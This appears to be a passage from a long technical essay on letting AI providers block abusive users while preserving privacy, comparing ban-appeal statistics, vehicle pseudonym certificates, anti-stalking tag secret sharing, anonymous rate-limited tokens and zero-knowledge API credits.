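Providers sometimes ban accounts by mistake, so people need a way to appeal. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded in each period.

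These figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because many of the accounts were probably fake, with owners who had little reason to appeal, and some innocent people may have given up or opened another account. But they help estimate the work that appeals would create. Anthropic received about 280 appeals a day in the second half of 2025. Suppose a provider blocked the 100,000 innocent users whom the threshold of one flags every day. If they appealed at the same rate as Anthropic's banned users, the provider would receive 3,600 appeals a day. Innocent people would probably appeal more often than that.

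An appeal also requires a link between a person and a record. Suppose the provider blocks one of the patient's daily pseudonyms because a classifier misread a question about a toxic drug. To appeal, she has to show that the pseudonym was hers and explain why she asked. The small service's staff can't confirm that it was hers if the service has destroyed the key that produced its pseudonyms. Otherwise, they can confirm it but will learn which prompts she wrote that day. She may prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected and wait until midnight, when the block ends.

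### Banned users who go elsewhere

A person banned by one company can use another company's model. The commentary *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) gives this as the main reason why monitoring inside a single company is not enough, and argues for central reporting so that developers can warn one another. Under the two American laws it compares, online services must report the child sexual abuse material they find but don't have to search for it, while banks must keep records of their customers and report large transactions.

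Requiring a company to report only what it finds might discourage it from looking. Requiring it to keep records would avoid that, but chatbot conversations can reveal far more than bank transfers do, so American courts might demand stronger safeguards. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse and deleting the data after a set time unless a court has issued a warrant.

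A warning can help another company recognise the person only if it contains something that both companies know about him. A daily pseudonym would match nothing in the second company's records. A name or a card number might match, but companies that exchanged such details could also connect the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong.

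## Rotating credentials that can be linked after abuse

A provider has to link an abuser's requests to one another to keep him out, but it doesn't need to link the patient's. Conditional linkability aims to make only the abuser's requests linkable. Pseudonyms stay unlinkable unless an event the designers specified in advance occurs, such as proven abuse. Engineers have designed versions of this for cars, for the tags people attach to their keys, and for anonymous tokens that limit how often someone can use a service.

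### Twenty certificates a week

Cars sign their safety messages, up to ten a second, under a pseudonym. The pseudonym is a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the sender. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of rotating certificates that carmakers developed under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation.

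An early version gave each car a different certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 in total. More than 95 percent would have gone unused, because the average driver commutes for less than an hour a day. In the later design, a car gets at least 20 certificates for each week, all valid for the whole week, and can store one to three years' worth. The car's software decides when to switch between them. If a car uses a certificate twice, an eavesdropper can link the two occasions, but only within that week.

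If a car has 20 valid certificates at once, someone who breaks into its computer could pose as 20 cars. Khodaei and Papadimitratos assume that a secure chip in each car prevents this by allowing only one certificate to be used at a time.

The system also has to protect drivers from the people who run it. It divides the work among separate organisations, at least two of which would have to collude to track a car:

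- The registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates, but it receives the finished certificates in encrypted form and cannot read them.
- The certificate authority makes the certificates. It receives the requests one at a time, shuffled with those of other cars, so it doesn't know which certificates go to the same car.
- Two linkage authorities each supply a secret number for every certificate.

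### How revocation works

The numbers from the two linkage authorities make it possible to link a car's certificates later. Each authority starts with a random seed for the car and replaces it every week with a hash of the previous one. For authority x and week i, the seed is

s_x(i) = H(id_x ‖ s_x(i − 1)),

where id_x is the authority's own identification number, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and H is the first 16 bytes of a standard hash function. Anyone who has the seed for week 30 can calculate the seed for week 31 and every later week. Nobody can feasibly calculate the seed for week 29, because that would mean reversing the hash.

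From each week's seed, the authority derives a random-looking number p_x(i, j) for each of the car's certificates, numbered j. The certificate authority combines the numbers from both linkage authorities into a linkage value, which it puts in the certificate:

v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j).

The ⊕ operation compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. A linkage authority that knows only one of the strings can't predict the result, which also depends on the other, so neither authority can recognise a car's certificates on its own.

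Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that deliberately reports its position three metres to the left, which sets off warnings in oncoming cars. Those cars report it to a misbehaviour authority, and the system removes it in five steps:

1. The misbehaviour authority asks the certificate authority for the encrypted numbers behind the linkage values in the reports.
2. It asks one linkage authority whether two of these numbers belong to the same car. The answer can be a plain yes or no.
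3. If it decides to remove the car, it notifies the registration authority, which refuses the car any new certificates. The registration authority doesn't reveal which car it is.
4. Both linkage authorities hand over the car's seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them.
5. Every other car uses the seeds to calculate the linkage values of the revoked car's certificates, and ignores any message that carries one.

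Publishing two seeds is much cheaper than publishing a list of certificates, which could run to 3,120 for a car with a three-year supply.

Once the seeds are public, anyone who has recorded the car's messages can link those from the current week onwards, including any it sent that week before it misbehaved. The public can't link messages from earlier weeks. The authorities could link those if they worked together, because the linkage authorities keep each car's first seed and can calculate all the later ones from it.

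In 2018, the system was moving from research to a proof of concept, and the Department of Transportation planned to use it in pilot projects. The department had proposed making the radios compulsory in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Experts had disagreed about whether to revoke pseudonyms at all. According to *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016), standards bodies wanted to revoke only a vehicle's long-term credential. Under that rule, a car with three years of stored certificates could keep misbehaving until they ran out.

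### Tags that follow their owners, or someone else

A location tag is a small Bluetooth transmitter attached to keys or bags. Nearby phones pick up a lost tag's signal and report where it is, so the owner can find it. Anyone with receivers along a street could use the same signal to follow the owner, so tags change the identifiers they broadcast. But in hundreds of cases, some of which ended in murder, criminals have hidden tags in other people's bags or cars to follow them. A phone can warn its user about a hidden tag only if it can recognise the tag from one hour to the next, and frequent changes of identifier prevent that.

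Apple's AirTags change their identifier every 15 minutes when they are near their owner's device and every 24 hours when they are not. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), a draft that engineers from Apple and Google submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes the same two periods for all manufacturers. According to the draft, the longer period gives phones time to detect that a tag is travelling with someone. The survey *SoK* (Kumar, Ortega Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reports that lost tags from Google and Samsung also change their identifier every 24 hours.

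The compromise leaves some honest people exposed. If a woman borrows her husband's car and his tag is on the keys, the tag is away from his phone, so it broadcasts the same identifier all day. Eldridge, Beck and colleagues say in *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (2024) that this happens routinely, because people share belongings but can't easily pair an AirTag with several owners' devices.

Their alternative relies on how long a tag stays within range of a receiver. A tag hidden on a stalker's victim is near the victim almost constantly, whereas a shop's receiver that tracks passers-by picks up each tag only briefly. In their scheme, a tag changes its pseudonym every four seconds or every minute, and sends a small piece of a secret identifier with each one. A phone that collects nearly all the pieces from one hour can reconstruct the identifier. A receiver that collects too few can't reconstruct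 it, or even tell which pieces came from the same tag.

A simpler method would be to give the tag 60 identifiers, one for each minute, and repeat them every hour. But a shop that received the same identifier at 9:05 and 10:05 could immediately link the two visits.

### Threshold secret sharing

The pieces come from threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a certain number of them are needed to recover it. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. From the shares (1, 12) and (2, 17), we can see that the line rises by 5 at each step to the right, so it crosses the axis at 12 − 5 = 7, which is the secret. Someone with only (1, 12) can't work this out, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height.

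A curve that needs more points gives a higher threshold. Three points determine a parabola, and 42 points determine a curve of degree 41.

The victim's phone also receives shares from other people's tags, and it doesn't know which ones belong together. Any two points lie on a line, so two shares that do so may still come from different tags. But if the phone receives (1, 12), (2, 17), (3, 22) and (4, 9), the first three lie on the same line, which would be unlikely if they came from different tags. The phone therefore needs more shares than it would if only one tag were nearby. Eldridge and colleagues set one threshold below which the shares reveal nothing and a higher one above which the phone can identify the tag.

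| New pseudonym every | Shares sent in an hour | Number that reveals nothing | Number needed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 900 | Up to 591 | 825 |
| 1 minute | 60 | Up to 41 | 59 |

Both versions hide an owner from a continuous observer for about 40 minutes and expose a stalker's tag after an hour. Between those times, neither version guarantees privacy or detection.

Each tag also gives its shares random horizontal positions. If every tag used positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, two different shares at position 1 would have to come from different tags, and an observer could use this to sort the shares by tag.

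The scheme works only if at most three tags are following the victim. If there were four, her phone would detect none of them. Eldridge and colleagues could raise the limit to six, but the four-second version would then hide honest owners for only 22 minutes. An observer with receivers everywhere would collect as many shares as a victim does, so the scheme gives no protection against him. It also can't distinguish a stalker's tag from a fellow passenger's tag that is away from its paired phone on a long train journey.

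Once the victim's phone has detected a tag by linking its pseudonyms, she can contact the tag and find it, but she doesn't learn the owner's name. She needs the manufacturer's help to re-identify the owner. With an AirTag, she can read the serial number and ask Apple's server for part of the owner's phone number or email address.

The IETF's *DULT Threat Model* (2025) mentions the technique as a demonstrated way to protect both the owner's privacy and the victim's safety. However, Apple, Google, Samsung and Tile all use other designs. Kumar and colleagues note that a tag using it would have to broadcast twice as often as Apple's, which would halve its battery life. Neither this technique nor the manufacturers' current systems can detect a homemade tag that a stalker has built to change its identifier often and send useless shares.

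### Anonymous tokens with a limit

In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) designed a credential that a subscriber can use anonymously up to a fixed number of times per period, such as ten times a day. The limit stops her from giving copies to all her friends. For each use, her software calculates a serial number from a secret key, the date and a counter that runs from 1 to 10. It sends the website this number and a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is correct, without revealing the key or the counter.

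The serial numbers look random, so the website can't link them. An eleventh use on the same day has to reuse one of the ten counters, which repeats a serial number. The website detects the repetition and can calculate the user's identity from the two uses. An optional feature keeps people anonymous if they only occasionally repeat a number by accident.

Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, is simpler. A user's device creates a random token and disguises it, and an issuer signs the disguised token. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. When the user uses the token, the issuer can confirm the signature but can't tell whose token it was. A second attempt to use the token fails, and the user stays anonymous. The issuer limits each person's use by deciding how many tokens to sign for them. Apple's devices have used such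 tokens since 2022 to spare people the puzzles that websites use to detect bots.

Software that sends thousands of requests would need thousands of tokens. Newer proposals, such as Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, let a device derive a fixed number of uses from one credential, as Camenisch and colleagues' scheme did, but a repeated use leads only to a refusal. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) recommends anonymous credentials for limiting traffic from AI agents without tracking users. The draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (IETF, 2026) says that such methods let a website limit how many requests each bot makes, but not keep a list of banned bots or audit what any of them has done.

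### Anonymous credits for AI models

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal, combine a limit of this kind with advance payment for AI models. It works as follows:

1. The user's software picks a secret key k. She deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds under fixed rules, and the contract adds a hash of k to a public list.
2. Each request uses a ticket, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The software calculates a = H(k, i) and hashes the prompt to get a number x. It then sends the prompt, x, y = k + a·x, and a hash of a, which serves as the ticket's serial number.
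3. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the sender is on the list, that the calculations are correct, and that (i + 1)·C ≤ D + R. Here C is the highest possible price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of her refunds so far.
4. The provider checks that nobody has used the serial number before, answers the prompt, and issues a signed refund if the answer cost less than C.

With a $100 deposit and a maximum price of 20 cents per request, she can send at least 500 requests. If each costs 5 cents, the refunds let her send almost 2,000.

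The formula for y describes a line like the one in the secret-sharing example. The key, k, is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each request reveals one point. If k is 7 and the slope, a, is 5, a prompt with x = 1 gives y = 12, and one with x = 2 gives y = 17. If she uses the same ticket for both prompts, the provider has two points on the same line and can calculate her key.

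Anyone who knows the key can take her deposit. The key also exposes much more than revocation does in the vehicle system. The serial numbers depend only on the key and the ticket number, so the provider can calculate them all and link every request in its records that she made with that key. The hash of the key also identifies her deposit, which could reveal her name if she bought the cryptocurrency from an exchange that checks its customers' identities. A reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* points out that, even without misuse, the deposit publicly shows that she uses a private AI service.

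A person who pays for thirty separate questions about a pathogen never commits the fraud of reusing a ticket. For harmful prompts, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy but can't keep, so it has no financial reason to accuse people falsely. The provider publishes the serial number of the offending ticket, and outsiders can see how often it imposes the penalty. The user is supposed to stay anonymous, but the proposal doesn't explain how the contract would find the right deposit, since the serial number is meant to hide whose ticket it was. One solution might be to make users prove, before each request or withdrawal, that none of their tickets is on the published list.

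A developer has built a demonstration that lacks the rate limit and the penalty that exposes a user's key. In replies to Crapis and Buterin, one critic doubted the system had a market and thought that rules on identity checks would stop OpenAI from adopting it. Another participant hoped that smaller, privacy-focused providers would adopt it first. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a simpler system, based on Privacy Pass, that also removes the link between an API key and a user's identity.

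### Who would issue the credentials?

The next table compares what it takes to link someone's activity under each design.

| Design | Trigger | What others can then link or learn |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle credentials | The misbehaviour authority's decision | Messages from the current week onwards |
| Eldridge and colleagues' tags | Nearly an hour close to the same phone | The tag's pseudonyms and its identifier |
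| Camenisch and colleagues' credential | Using a serial number twice | The user's identity |
| Privacy Pass | None | Nothing |
| Crapis and Buterin's credits | Using a ticket twice | All requests made with the key, and the deposit |

An AI provider that ran the whole vehicle system could link anybody's requests at any time. To prevent this, independent organisations would need to hold the other parts, and somebody would have to pay them. The small service with 200 users could hardly arrange this alone. Many services could share one system, which would also hide each user among more people.

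*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) suggests a coordinator that publishes one list of valid identities and another of blocked ones. Users prove that they are on the first list and not on the second, without revealing which entry is theirs. That would let many providers enforce the same bans. But to block an abuser, the coordinator has to know which entry is the abuser's, and the proof given to the provider hides it.

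Blind signatures need fewer organisations, because the provider can sign the tokens and still not recognise them later. The patient could pay by card, collect 500 tokens and spend them over a month. She should collect them well in advance, since a token spent a minute after she got it would be as easy to trace as a quick Railgun withdrawal. A dishonest provider could also use a separate signing key for her tokens alone, so her device would have to check that the provider signs everyone's tokens with the same key.

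Whoever issues the credentials must also stop people from collecting several sets. With a limit of 200 exchanges a day per credential, the operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have needed 15,000 credentials at its peak, about four times the number of accounts it was using. That would be an obstacle only if credentials were hard to get. Checking identity documents would make them harder to get, but the issuer would then learn who uses the service, though not what they ask.

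### Who would judge abuse?

If a car reports a false position, several other cars can notice and report it independently. A prompt usually goes only to the provider, so either the provider judges it alone or somebody else has to read it too. The vehicle system also has no quick remedy for a mistaken decision, because a technician would have to set up the car's unit from scratch.

Yes-or-no answers from a separate linkage authority could limit what the provider learns. The provider would send the authority the credentials from requests its classifiers had flagged, without the prompts. The authority would reply only if at least five of those credentials in a month belonged to the same person, and the provider couldn't link any request its classifiers hadn't flagged. If one person asked thirty obviously dangerous questions in a month, the authority would reply after the fifth. The patient's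 questions would stay unlinked unless the classifiers wrongly flagged several of them.

Brecht and colleagues mention a possible extension that would let a linkage authority compare many certificates at once. They recommend that the authority limit such requests and keep records for auditors. An AI system would need the same precautions, because a provider could flag harmless prompts just to find out who wrote them.

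This arrangement would suit AI monitoring better than published seeds. A misbehaving car's past journeys matter little once other cars ignore it, but someone investigating a possible attack wants to know what the suspect has already learned. Published seeds would not connect the suspect's requests from earlier weeks, whereas the linkage authority could connect those that were flagged.

Conditional linkability could also make appeals less intrusive. With Crapis and Buterin's credits, the patient's software could in principle produce a zero-knowledge proof that a penalised ticket was hers, without revealing her key. The reviewer would read one prompt and learn nothing about her other requests.

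### Can a counter recognise misuse?

The tag scheme and the tokens need no judge because they count things software can measure, such as minutes near a phone or requests sent. A limit on all requests would not catch a person who asks one dangerous question a day, since many ordinary users send more requests than that, but a limit on flagged requests might.

For example, a provider could give everyone five tokens a month and require one with every request. If its classifier doesn't flag the request, the provider signs a new token to replace the used one. Most users would never run out. The person with thirty questions about growing a pathogen would lose his fifth token on day five and could not use the service again until the next month. The permanent identifier in the earlier example also held him to five answers, but here the provider doesn't have to link any of his requests. He would also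 have few chances to test which wordings the classifier misses, since he would lose a token each time it flagged a request.

If suspicious-looking requests were spread at random among the 10 million innocent users in the earlier example, about 160 of them would lose all five tokens in a 30-day month. But a virologist who sends one such request a day would be locked out within the first week. The provider could give virologists more tokens, but those tokens would have to differ from other people's, so each virologist would be anonymous only among other virologists.

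This method would stop the suspect without identifying him, so the provider could not investigate him or warn anyone. Threshold secret sharing could let the provider identify him after enough flagged requests, if each request carried a share of the user's identity and the provider could use only the shares from flagged requests. Apple planned a similar system in 2021 for photos uploaded to iCloud. Apple could have opened a user's matching photos only after about 30 of them matched a list of known child sexual abuse images, and the cryptography would have made the shares from other photos useless. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

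No such list exists for prompts, because people can word a dangerous question in countless ways. The provider has to run a classifier on the text instead. Users would have to trust the provider to ignore the shares from unflagged requests, or rely on an outside check of its software.

None of these methods would catch misuse in which every request looks harmless, because the count would stay at zero. A simple limit on volume might have slowed the operator of the dating apps with invented users, but it would have affected any legitimate business of the same size.

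### When the text links the sessions anyway

An unlinkable credential ensures only that the credential itself doesn't connect two requests. If the provider can link them by their text, it can do so even when no abuse has occurred.

The length and timing of requests can also reveal that they came from the same person. In a reply to Crapis and Buterin, a former Hugging Face engineer listed three such clues: the length of the answer, the delay before it starts and the size of the refund. He proposed charging for a few fixed lengths instead of giving refunds, and estimated that this would cost users 20 to 40 percent more. He also described a flaw in vLLM, a program for running AI models, which answered faster when a prompt began with text it had recently processed. By measuring the delay, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether two requests began with the same text. The developers have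 since fixed the flaw, but the engineer argues that any server that reuses earlier work like this can leak similar information.

Location tags have the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that Bluetooth devices could be recognised by their hardware and timing even when their identifiers changed.

Unlinkable AI credits seem worthwhile for most people. One participant in the discussion of the credits thought the effort pointless, because a long-term user's prompts will eventually identify him. Another replied that payment and content are separate problems, and that nobody gives up encrypted web connections just because websites can recognise browsers in other ways. If someone pastes his CV into one session and pays with unlinkable credits, the provider knows who he is in that session but can't automatically attach his name to the others. The patient's credits would keep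 her question about soup separate from her questions about her liver, but the provider could still use the content of her questions about the disease to link them from one day to the next.
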